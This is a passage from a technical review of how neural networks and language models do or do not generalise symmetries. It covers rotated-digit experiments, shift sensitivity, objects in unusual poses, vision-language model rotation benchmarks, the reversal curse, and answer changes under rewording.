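Tomàs and colleagues then took the adapted kernel from a run of this kind, for addition modulo 29, and used it as the starting point for training on a random half of the table. The model answered a held-out pair $(b,a)$ correctly whenever $(a,b)$ was in the training set. It got every other test pair wrong, including both $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ when neither was in training. The starting kernel already treated $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ as similar, so one label was enough for both. The model had learned this similarity from an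 earlier training set that contained both orders of every pair.

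## Can an image network carry a symmetry from some classes to others?

Ordinary image networks carry a symmetry from one class to another only weakly. A network that has seen nine digits at every angle can still misread the tenth at the one angle where it never saw that digit. This matters because real data usually show some classes at more angles than others. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) gives the example of a child who sees a few toys from every side but most heavy furniture only upright. If networks learned rotation as a general rule, training on the toys would be enough for them to recognize rotated furniture.

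### Rotated digits with one pose missing

Perin and Deny tested this with MNIST's handwritten digits. They rotated every image in equal steps around the full circle, then set aside the upright images of one digit, say 5. The training set was a random 90% of the remaining images, and included 5s at all the other angles and every other digit at every angle. They tested the networks on the other 10% and, separately, on the upright 5s. They repeated this for each of the ten digits.

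They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with the Adam optimiser. With eight angles, 45 degrees apart, all three did about as well on the ordinary test images as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help, so there was no sign of "grokking", in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Accuracy on the missing pose rose for all three networks as the number of angles increased, and with enough angles they succeeded.

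With eight angles, the training set already included nine digits at every angle, which was enough evidence for a network that could learn the rotation rule. The gain from smaller steps looks more like interpolation than learning the rule, because with 36 angles the nearest training 5s are tilted by only 10 degrees and look much like an upright 5.

A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9 and a 9 look like a 6, so some of the test errors on these digits are not caused by a failure to learn rotation.

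### The error on a single missing point

Perin and Deny explain the result using a very wide network, whose kernel stays fixed during training. They start with two orbits of $N$ points each, one labelled +1 and the other −1. Points from the two orbits alternate around a ring, and the similarity between any two points depends only on how many steps separate them. The kernel matrix of pairwise similarities is therefore circulant, meaning each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

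The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves around the ring. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how easily the kernel fits the corresponding wave. Alternating labels form the fastest possible wave, with eigenvalue $\lambda_N$. If one point labelled +1 is missing and kernel regression predicts its value from all the others, the error is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle},$$

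where the denominator is the mean of all $2N$ inverse eigenvalues. The prediction is $1-\varepsilon$, so it has the right sign when $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

The proof takes only a few steps. Kernel regression gives the missing point the value that minimises $y^\top K^{-1}y$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix and $y$ lists the values at all $2N$ points. Write $y=u-\varepsilon e$, where $u$ contains the true labels and $e$ is 1 at the missing point and 0 elsewhere. Setting the derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ to zero gives

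$$\varepsilon=\frac{e^\top K^{-1}u}{e^\top K^{-1}e}.$$

Because $u$ is an eigenvector, $K^{-1}u=\lambda_N^{-1}u$, and the numerator is $\lambda_N^{-1}$. The denominator is a diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$. Since $K^{-1}$ is circulant, its diagonal entries all equal the mean of the inverse eigenvalues.

The smallest interesting case has two points in each class. Let the first row of the kernel matrix be $(1,a,b,a)$, where $a$ is a point's similarity to each of its two neighbours, both in the other class, and $b$ is its similarity to the other point in its own class. The eigenvalues are $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ (twice) and $1-2a+b$, which belongs to the alternating wave.

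| a | b | Eigenvalues (alternating wave last) | Error | Prediction, where +1 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.29 | −1.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the missing point is more similar to the other class than to its own, and the prediction has the wrong sign. The second row moves the classes apart. The third keeps the original distance between classes but makes the two members of each orbit more similar, as smaller rotation steps would. Perin and Deny therefore explain success by the separation between classes and the density of the orbits. In pixel space, rotated digits can have classes that are too close together and orbits that are too sparse, so an upside-down 4 may be closer to a 6 than to an upright 4.

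In all three rows, the training set contains the whole orbit of the class labelled −1. A method designed to detect symmetries could use that orbit as evidence about the incomplete one, but kernel regression uses it only as a set of nearby points with the opposite label.

If $b=1$ and $a$ is below 1, the eigenvalue $1-b$ is zero, its inverse is infinite and the error vanishes. This happens when the network's design makes it ignore the transformation. Perin and Deny prove this for shifted images and a convolutional network whose last layer averages each feature over all positions. In their experiments with shifted digits, that network made no error on the missing point, while a convolutional network without averaging generalised badly. The averaging network also did surprisingly well on rotated digits, although its design does not guarantee this. Perin and Deny suspect that it detects local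 details that survive rotation, but they have no full explanation.

### How well does the theory describe trained networks?

The formula is exact for kernel regression with a circulant matrix and one missing point. Applying it to a neural network requires assuming infinite width and squared error. Real digits do not produce a circulant matrix, because the rotated copies of a 5 and a 7 do not alternate evenly around a ring. Perin and Deny make the matrix circulant by replacing the entries along each diagonal with their average, and they admit that nothing justifies this in advance. Even so, the formula tracked the exact kernel error across random pairs of digits, and it roughly matched the error of finite networks trained with Adam.

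They also extended it to all ten digits, with 13 original images of each, by averaging the errors over pairs of orbits. The predicted accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles, as did that of an ordinary fully connected network trained with cross-entropy. If the network had learned the rotation rule, it should at some point have become more accurate than predicted, but it did not. This is good evidence against a hidden mechanism for learning symmetries, at least in small networks with few images.

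This is weaker evidence about networks whose kernels change a lot during training. Perin and Deny say that such networks might learn symmetries in some cases. The addition experiment by Tomàs and colleagues gives some reason to think so, since their adapting kernel extended a symmetry to sums that were not in the training data.

### Blur transfers between categories better than rotation

Results are less uniform for photographs than for digits. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on both original and transformed images of some categories, but only on original images of the rest. They then tested the networks on transformed images from both groups. Their 12 transformations included rotation, blur, noise and colour changes. Most experiments used FaceScrub, in which each category is one person's face. On ImageNet they tested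 only blur, filtering and noise, because its objects already appear at different orientations.

The more categories the network had seen transformed, the better it recognised transformed images from the remaining categories. Robustness to blur and filtering transferred well, but accuracy under rotation rose by only a few percent. Jang and colleagues suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges the parts of an object over long distances, while blur leaves them in place. Transfer was also faster among faces than among ImageNet's more varied objects.

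When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed images from those categories almost perfectly and mistook transformed images from other categories for them. Associating the transformation with those few categories lowers the training loss. For example, if only one person's face ever appears upside down in training, being upside down identifies that person. In the rotated digits, being upright rules out a 5, because no upright digit in the training set is a 5.

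Jang and colleagues also looked for invariance inside the networks. If a neuron's activity is $f(x)$ on an image and $f(Tx)$ on the transformed version, its invariance is

$$1-\left|\frac{f(Tx)-f(x)}{f(Tx)+f(x)}\right|.$$

A neuron whose activity does not change when the image is transformed has an invariance score of 1, and one whose activity halves scores 0.67. The score is averaged only over images that activate the neuron, because a neuron that never responds would otherwise count as invariant. Networks with more invariant neurons did better on the categories they had not seen transformed. On the categories they had seen transformed, high accuracy did not require invariance. For rotation, some neurons specialised in upright images and others in rotated ones. A network can therefore be accurate on rotated images of some categories without learning an invariance that transfers to others.

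### Why small shifts change the answer

Azulay and Weiss (2019), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that shifting an image by a few pixels could change a convolutional network's answer, even though applying the same filter at every position in each layer should make shifts easy to handle. The main cause is subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some of its values to save computation.

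Suppose a layer outputs the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps only the first, third and fifth values, giving 0, 1, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the result is 0, 0, 0. Averaging over positions at the end cannot recover the lost 1. After five rounds of keeping every second value, the output is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, or about one in a thousand two-dimensional shifts. The averaging network of Perin and Deny avoided this problem because it kept every value and its images wrapped around at the edges.

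Smoothing before subsampling reduces the damage. If each value in the row is first averaged with the one to its right, both versions of the row give 0, 0.5, 0. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies this principle, called antialiasing, to a vision transformer. The resulting model was more robust than several standard transformers to realistic shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel and camera movements that push part of the scene out of view.

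A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, so even a one-pixel shift changes what each patch contains. *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples in which shifting a photograph this way changes which other image DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, places closest to it. In other examples, a small shift greatly changes the probability of the correct label.

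The average effect can be much smaller. *What DINO saw* (2026) transformed photographs, extracted DINOv2's features, returned the features to their original positions and used a simple classifier to label each region. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and 1 is perfect.

| Transformation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.762 |
| Shift with wrap-around | 0.760 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.476 |
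| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.456 |

Training data probably explains much of why the model handles shifts better than rotations, although its architecture guarantees consistent answers under neither. Photographers put objects at every position in the frame but rarely hold the camera sideways or upside down, so the training images vary far more in position than in orientation.

### Objects in unusual poses

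Rotating an object in three dimensions is harder still, because it hides some parts and reveals others. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested 38 networks on rendered objects, and their accuracy fell by 14.5% to 45.5% in unusual poses. On real photographs taken from many sides, accuracy was on average only 5.2% lower than on a standard test, so tests on rendered objects in arbitrary poses probably exaggerate the everyday problem.

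Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds and asked viewers to choose between two names for each image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
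| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The five networks were almost always right about the upright objects, so about a third of their answers about rotated objects must have contradicted their answers about the same objects upright. The same networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees, so the unfamiliar look of rendered images was not the main cause of the contradictions.

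However, the choice of images lowered the networks' scores. Ollikka and colleagues picked 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and they offered its wrong answer as the alternative name. The five networks averaged 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the other 51. EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the two groups by that rate would raise the networks' average to roughly 76%. But people scored nearly 100% on both groups.

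More training images alone did not close the gap. SWAG, the best of the five networks, was trained on 3.6 billion images and reached 70.1% on rotated objects. Gemini came close to human accuracy, but the Claude model released around the same time did worse than SWAG. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can use the two names to reinterpret the picture. They say another possible explanation is that Gemini's training data was different.

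### Have larger models closed the gap?

Recent models have nearly closed this gap for photographs, but it remains much larger for sparse drawings. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. The table shows how often the models correctly answered yes.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Handwritten characters | Printed English letters |
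|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 18.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Comparing the two Qwen models is the closest thing here to a test of scale. The larger model did better than the smaller one by 36 percentage points on photographs but by only 10 on sketches. The handwritten characters come from 50 scripts, many of them rare online, so they resemble the incomplete digit in the MNIST experiment. A model that had learned rotation as a general rule should handle them about as well as familiar objects.

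Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiarity and meaning instead of geometry. The drop in accuracy from photographs to sketches supports this, since both sets show the same kinds of object at the same angles. The results on printed letters fit less well, because English letters in Times New Roman are among the most familiar shapes on the internet, yet GPT-5.2 did worse on them than on handwriting from rare scripts. Models were also more accurate when the question was reworded to ask whether two images showed the same object, so part of the low score may come from a bias against answering that one image is a rotation of another. Nobody outside the companies knows how many rotated images were in the training data for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, so having more of them could explain the models' success on photographs without any general rule.

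Other benchmarks test whether models can reason about the rotation itself. In *RotBench* (2025), the smaller Qwen2.5-VL identified 99% of upright images as upright but only 5% of upside-down images as upside down. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that 12 models detected an object's rotation 87.8% of the time on average but were poor at estimating the angle. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity estimated coarse angles much better than the models' own answers did, so that activity contained some information about the angle that the models didn't use in their answers. Models tested in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) could recognise a rotated image but could not reliably predict what an image would look like after a half turn.

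These failures concern something closer to equivariance than to invariance, since a perfectly invariant model could not predict the angle. Low scores on these benchmarks therefore do not show that a model would misclassify a rotated car as a truck.

For small shifts, larger models have no clear advantage. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved photographs sideways by up to 16 pixels, with wrap-around, and asked the same question about each version. GPT-4o changed its answer for at least one shift on 19% of the images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 17%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL also changed on 17%, and its 3-billion-parameter version on 24%, though on a larger set of images. A single shift changed far fewer answers, about 8% for GPT-4o.

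GPT-4o also changed about 8% of its answers after padding, rescaling or a 30-degree rotation. The similar rate across these changes could partly reflect randomness in the commercial service. That explanation is less plausible for the open models, which Rosenfeld and colleagues ran with random sampling turned off. Asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, the 7-billion-parameter model switched from yes to no when the picture was moved by two pixels. The probabilities changed by large amounts, so the switch was not just a small shift between two nearly equal answers.

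*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of error in vision-language models that reason at length before answering. The effects of small changes from ordinary image capture and processing can build up as the model writes out its reasoning. A different word early on leads to different later steps, so two nearly identical images can end with different answers.

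## Why does learning "A is B" not teach a language model "B is A"?

A language model that learns a fact in one order often cannot produce it in the other. Next-word training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A but doesn't necessarily change the probability of A after B. Researchers can test this more cleanly than they can test rotation, because they can invent facts and keep every reversed sentence out of the training data, making coverage of the transformed input exactly zero. Reversing a fact changes the right answer predictably, because the old answer moves into the question and part of the old question becomes the answer.

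### Invented people, described in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented facts about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means they trained the existing model further on this small new dataset. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, thirty always with the description first, and thirty in both orders in separate documents, to give the models examples of reversible facts. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order it appeared in, for a total of 3,600 documents.

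The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered newly worded questions about the one-order facts:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% partly reflects strict scoring, because the model had to reproduce a whole description word for word.

A model with zero accuracy could still have partly learned the reversed fact. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues gave the models a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the dataset. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three runs each. None of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. A larger dataset of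 40,000 documents did not help the smallest model, and Llama models failed in the same way.

This check on probabilities matters more than the accuracy because language models learn to predict what people write, so a model might have inferred a fact and still not state it. But people often state a fact in both orders, so for a good predictor of text, training on "A is B" should raise the probability of "B is A" at least a little.

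Berglund and colleagues also tested models on facts about real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from each pair and asked for a child, it named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for only 33% of the pairs. A model that could reverse everything it knew would have scored 100%, since GPT-4 had already named the parent in every pair. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but the original Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same gap. The test is still indirect because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data stated each fact in one order or both.

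### What the gradient changes

A next-word model builds the probability of a sentence from left to right, so its cross-entropy loss on "A is B" is

$$-\log p(A)-\log p(\text{is}\mid A)-\log p(B\mid A\text{ is}).$$

The probability of A after "B is" does not appear.

The same weights produce both predictions, however, so training on one could still improve the other. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2024) examines this in a bilinear model. Each word has a fixed vector, and the logit of the word $y$ after the word $x$ is $x^\top\Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is a matrix of trainable weights. If the vectors are one-hot, the entry $\Theta_{ij}$ is the logit of word $j$ after word $i$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the sequence "$i$ $j$" raises $\Theta_{ij}$ by $\eta(1-p(j\mid i))$ and lowers every other entry in row $i$. It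 does not change row $j$, which contains the reverse logit $\Theta_{ji}$.

Suppose the only words are Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan, and all the weights start at zero. One step of size 1 on "Alice Bob" raises the probability of Bob after Alice from 0.25 to about 0.475. The probability of Alice after Bob stays at 0.25, however long training continues. If the word vectors are not one-hot, the step changes the reverse logit, but only in proportion to the inner product of the two words' vectors. For random unit vectors with 768 coordinates, this product is typically about 0.04 in magnitude.

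Zhu and colleagues proved that this small overlap is not enough. Their training set contains many pairs of words in both orders and one pair in a single order. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the training loss and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the missing reversal. For any small $\epsilon$, if the vectors have enough coordinates, then with high probability

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(0)}\ge\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(t)}{\mathcal{L}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

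at every time $t$ during training. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a millionfold fall in the training loss leaves the reversal loss at 87% or more of its starting value. They also showed that the training loss can fall below any chosen threshold while the right answer to the reversed question still has a probability below $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of words. In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, that is 0.002, or twice the chance level.

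The model class contains functions that reverse every fact, namely those with a symmetric $\Theta$. These functions also fit the training data, but gradient descent does not find them, even though the data include all the other pairs in both orders.

### Adding sentences that contain no new facts

A real model also reads a word for the relation, such as "husband" or "wife". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that is trained to name each woman's husband and then tested on naming each man's wife. The attention weights are fixed, and the vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband". Gradient descent again has a maximum-margin bias, which here favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). If the training set contains only the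 forward facts, the block of weights from husbands to wives stays at zero. Every woman then gets the same logit, so the model does no better than chance.

Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds sentences that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which matrix has the smallest norm. A simplified version with one couple shows how. Let the columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, the rows for the answers Alice and Bob, and $t$ for the reverse weight, from Bob to Alice:

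$$\begin{pmatrix}0&t\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix contains only the forward fact, and its nuclear norm, $1+|t|$, is smallest at $t=0$. The right matrix also maps each person to themselves. Its nuclear norm is $\sqrt{5-2t+t^2}$ for $t$ up to 1 and $1+t$ beyond that, so it falls from 2.24 at $t=0$ to its minimum of 2 at $t=1$. The preference for a small norm therefore fills in the missing fact. Ma and colleagues proved that their one-layer transformer then ranks the correct wife above every other answer.

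The remedy worked only partly in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. Trained on the forward facts alone, the model answered no reversed questions correctly. Adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy reached about 50% when the training data instead included "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names in tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. The model also learned the shortcut of copying the name in the question, and sometimes answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

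The successful sentences contain more than an identity. Unlike the forward facts, they make Alice the answer to a question about a wife, although that question does not include Bob's name. The result therefore shows that a next-word model does not need to see each fact in reverse, but it does not show that sentences without any relation in them are enough.

### Filling in blanks

Other remedies change what the model has to predict. In masked training, the model fills in blanked-out words in a sentence using the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared this with a variant for next-word models, in which the model is given a copy of the sentence with blanks and then predicts the full sentence. Most facts appeared in both orders, and the models were tested on the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one order. Models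 trained on ordinary next-word prediction scored near zero on all the datasets.

| Dataset | Masked training | Next-word training after a blanked copy | Either method, if the first name is never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't fairly compare the methods on the last two datasets, because the models differed in size and design. The last column is more informative because it shows that reversal failed completely when training on "A is B" never blanked out A, so that the models never had to predict A from B. These methods therefore work by training the model to predict A from B, which next-word training on "A is B" leaves out.

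That prediction keeps the words in their original order, since blanking A gives "blank is B", while the reversed question has the form "B is blank". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain why learning carries over from one to the other in masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks over several rounds. In a one-layer version, the word B adds $\alpha Y_{A,B}$ to the logit of A at the blank. The attention weight $\alpha$ depends on the words' positions, but $Y_{A,B}$, the support that B gives to A, does not. Training on "blank is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model uses the same $Y_{A,B}$ to answer the reversed question.

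They tested this on pairs of letters in sequences of 10 to 40 symbols, always training with the lower-case letter first. The masked models answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions correctly, and an ordinary next-word model answered none. The result depended strongly on how the model encodes position, as these figures for sequences of ten symbols show:

| Encoding of position | Forward accuracy | Reverse accuracy |
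|---|---|---|
| A learned vector added to each word | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE, which rotates the vectors that attention compares | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi, which adjusts attention by distance | 99.7% | 99.8% |

If a model adds a position vector to each word, how strongly B predicts A depends on B's position, so less of that association carries over to the reversed order. RoPE and ALiBi instead use position only to adjust the attention weights. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, training on facts in one order also raised the probability of the correct answer in the reverse order, though it remained lower than in the forward order.

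Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs that a model which can answer in both directions stores one fact instead of two. They found that the network's internal activity when it recalled B from A was very different from its activity when it recalled A from B. A linear classifier also could not tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to some other fact, though which other facts it confused with the reverse depended on the training method. These results suggest that the models store two separate entries, although a nonlinear link between them remains possible. This agrees with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which recalling A from B uses the weight $Y_{A,B}$ and recalling B from A uses a different weight, $Y_{B,A}$. Masked training raises both weights because it blanks each word in turn. A model that learned the two directions separately could presumably also forget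 or revise one without the other.

### When is the reverse valid?

Not every sentence of the form "A is B" implies "B is A". Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that treated both orders alike could lead a model to infer "tall is John" from "John is tall". A symmetric $\Theta$ in their model would have this fault. Jeon and colleagues leave open when masked models reverse too much. Every reversal in their letter experiment was valid, so reversing everything could not hurt a model's score.

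The objection does not explain the original result, since each description of an invented celebrity applied to only one person. But models might fail because they do not know the inverse of each relation. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated knowledge of the relation from the order of the names. They trained small next-word models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the text stated only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". When asked who the son of A was, which uses the inverse relation but keeps A before B, the models answered B with over 95% accuracy in the best settings. When the question gave B and required A, accuracy dropped sharply. Training on both orders reduced the drop, and a diffusion model did not show the drop at all. The order of the names therefore seems to matter more than the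 meaning of the relation.

### Names and the people they refer to

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue against other accounts that next-word prediction itself is not the obstacle. They trained ordinary transformers with cross-entropy, representing each person by a single trainable vector in place of a name. The training data contained many facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one. The models learned to reverse the test facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975 at their best point in training. This score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. When each person had a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0% in every version they tried.

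This is consistent with the bilinear theorem, because that theorem assumes fixed word vectors. Suppose the logit of $y$ as the husband of $x$ is $x^\top\Theta_h y$, and the logit of $x$ as the wife of $y$ is $y^\top\Theta_w x$. If training on other couples has made $\Theta_w=\Theta_h^\top$, the two logits are always equal. A model that learns a new marriage by changing the two people's vectors then learns it in both directions. If the vectors are fixed, the model has to change $\Theta_h$ instead, and the two logits are no longer always equal.

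Wang and Sun conjecture that names cause two problems. A transformer reads a name in its lower layers and produces one in its upper layers, and it may represent the same person differently in the two places. Similar names also interfere with each other. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of two people, computed from hidden activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the last layer's weights changes $a$ by

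$$\Delta a=-\eta\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

If $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2=1$ and $\alpha^\top\beta=0.5$, the vector for the first person also receives half of the correction meant for the second.

To test the first conjecture, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict a person's vector instead of the words in the person's name. The model learned to reverse facts, but less well when it had more layers or when more people shared a first or last name. Adding a layer that keeps different names apart greatly improved its ability to reverse facts, but adding the same layer to an ordinary next-word model did not help. This is good evidence that consistent representations matter, but the remedy is limited because the designers had to know where in the network a person's vector would be and assume that each name refers to one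 person.

### Why facts in the prompt are easier

Models can usually reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each statement about an invented celebrity in GPT-3's prompt, after three worked examples, and almost every size of the model reversed every statement. So the models could draw the inference, but fine-tuning did not make them draw it.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared two ways of giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same celebrity dataset. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right about the reversals. After fine-tuning on the dataset, it was almost always wrong. It had to choose among four names, so random guessing would have scored 25%. It scored lower because it tended to choose wrong names that had been answers during fine-tuning.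 A score near zero therefore reflects both the missing reverse link and a learned tendency to produce certain names.

When the prompt contains "A is B", the model can answer the reversed question by finding B in the prompt and copying the name beside it, without any stored link from B to A. Ordinary documents often state a fact in one order and repeat it in the other, so pretraining (the initial training on a very large body of text) covers this pattern well, even if the particular fact is new.

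Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a language model to write out rewordings, reversals and other consequences of the training statements, and added these to the dataset. The method works by including the reversed sentences in the training data. On the celebrity reversals, fine-tuning on the expanded dataset did about as well as putting the facts in the prompt.

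Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. One dataset described a hierarchy of categories like that of animals, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also be trained on "eagles have wings", which gives it another link from eagles to birds. Putting the facts in the prompt or fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset still gave better results.

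### How much of the problem remains in larger models?

Pretraining data often contain both orders of a fact, which can hide the reversal curse in everyday use. A model that answers both "Who was the first woman in space?" and "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" may have been trained on both versions many times. Failures should then be most common for facts that texts nearly always state in only one order, such as the names of celebrities' parents.

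Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the remaining gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked about each in the order of the article and in reverse. They counted only facts that a model could complete when given the preceding text of the article, to exclude those it had never learned. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. All but one of the models recalled fewer facts in reverse. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

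These gaps are far smaller than the near-total failure on invented facts, but the two tests measure different things. The facts taken from Wikipedia also appear elsewhere, so the models' training data probably included many of them in both orders. The figures measure how often current training data compensate for the missing generalisation. They do not show that GPT-5 would reverse a fact that appeared in its training data in only one order.

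Calderon and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to recall an association that the models store in both directions. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. But when A is among the choices, a model could also start from A, recall B and see that it matches the question, which uses only the forward link. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, by letting the model propose names and check each one. The results fit either explanation, but only the recall explanation requires a stored link from B to A.

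## How often do language models change their answer when a question is reworded?

When a question is reworded, language models change their answer at measured rates ranging from about 3% for a strong model on school mathematics to nearly half for some small models. Part of that range comes from differences in how researchers count changes. A reworded question has the same right answer as the original, unlike a reversed fact.

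### Measuring a change of answer

*Same Question, Different Answers* uses GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions, then filters the results because a rewording can change what is being asked. A program first discards any rewording that shares 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether each remaining one asks for exactly the same information, and a second model checks that the original and the rewording each imply the other. People who compared about 1,250 of the surviving pairs judged that both questions asked the same thing 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, so a few faulty rewordings probably remain.

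Deterministic decoding removes the noise of random sampling, but it can make a small change look large. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another switches its answer, even though the probability barely changed. The alternative is to sample many answers to each wording and compare the two sets.

Agreement also needs its own score, because average accuracy can hide the changes. Suppose a model answers five questions in three wordings each:

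| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | right |
| C | right | right | wrong |
| D | right | wrong | right |
| E | wrong | right | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is 80% in every column, yet three of the five questions have conflicting results. The model answers 40% of the questions correctly in all three wordings and every question correctly in at least one. A less strict measure, the mismatch rate, compares the result for the original wording with the most common result across all wordings. The two differ only on question E, so the mismatch rate is 20%.

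The share of questions with conflicting answers also grows with the number of rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, one rewording would produce a conflict on 5% of questions, five would produce one on 23%, and ten on 40%, so studies that use different numbers of rewordings aren't directly comparable on this measure.

### Five rewordings of 53,000 questions

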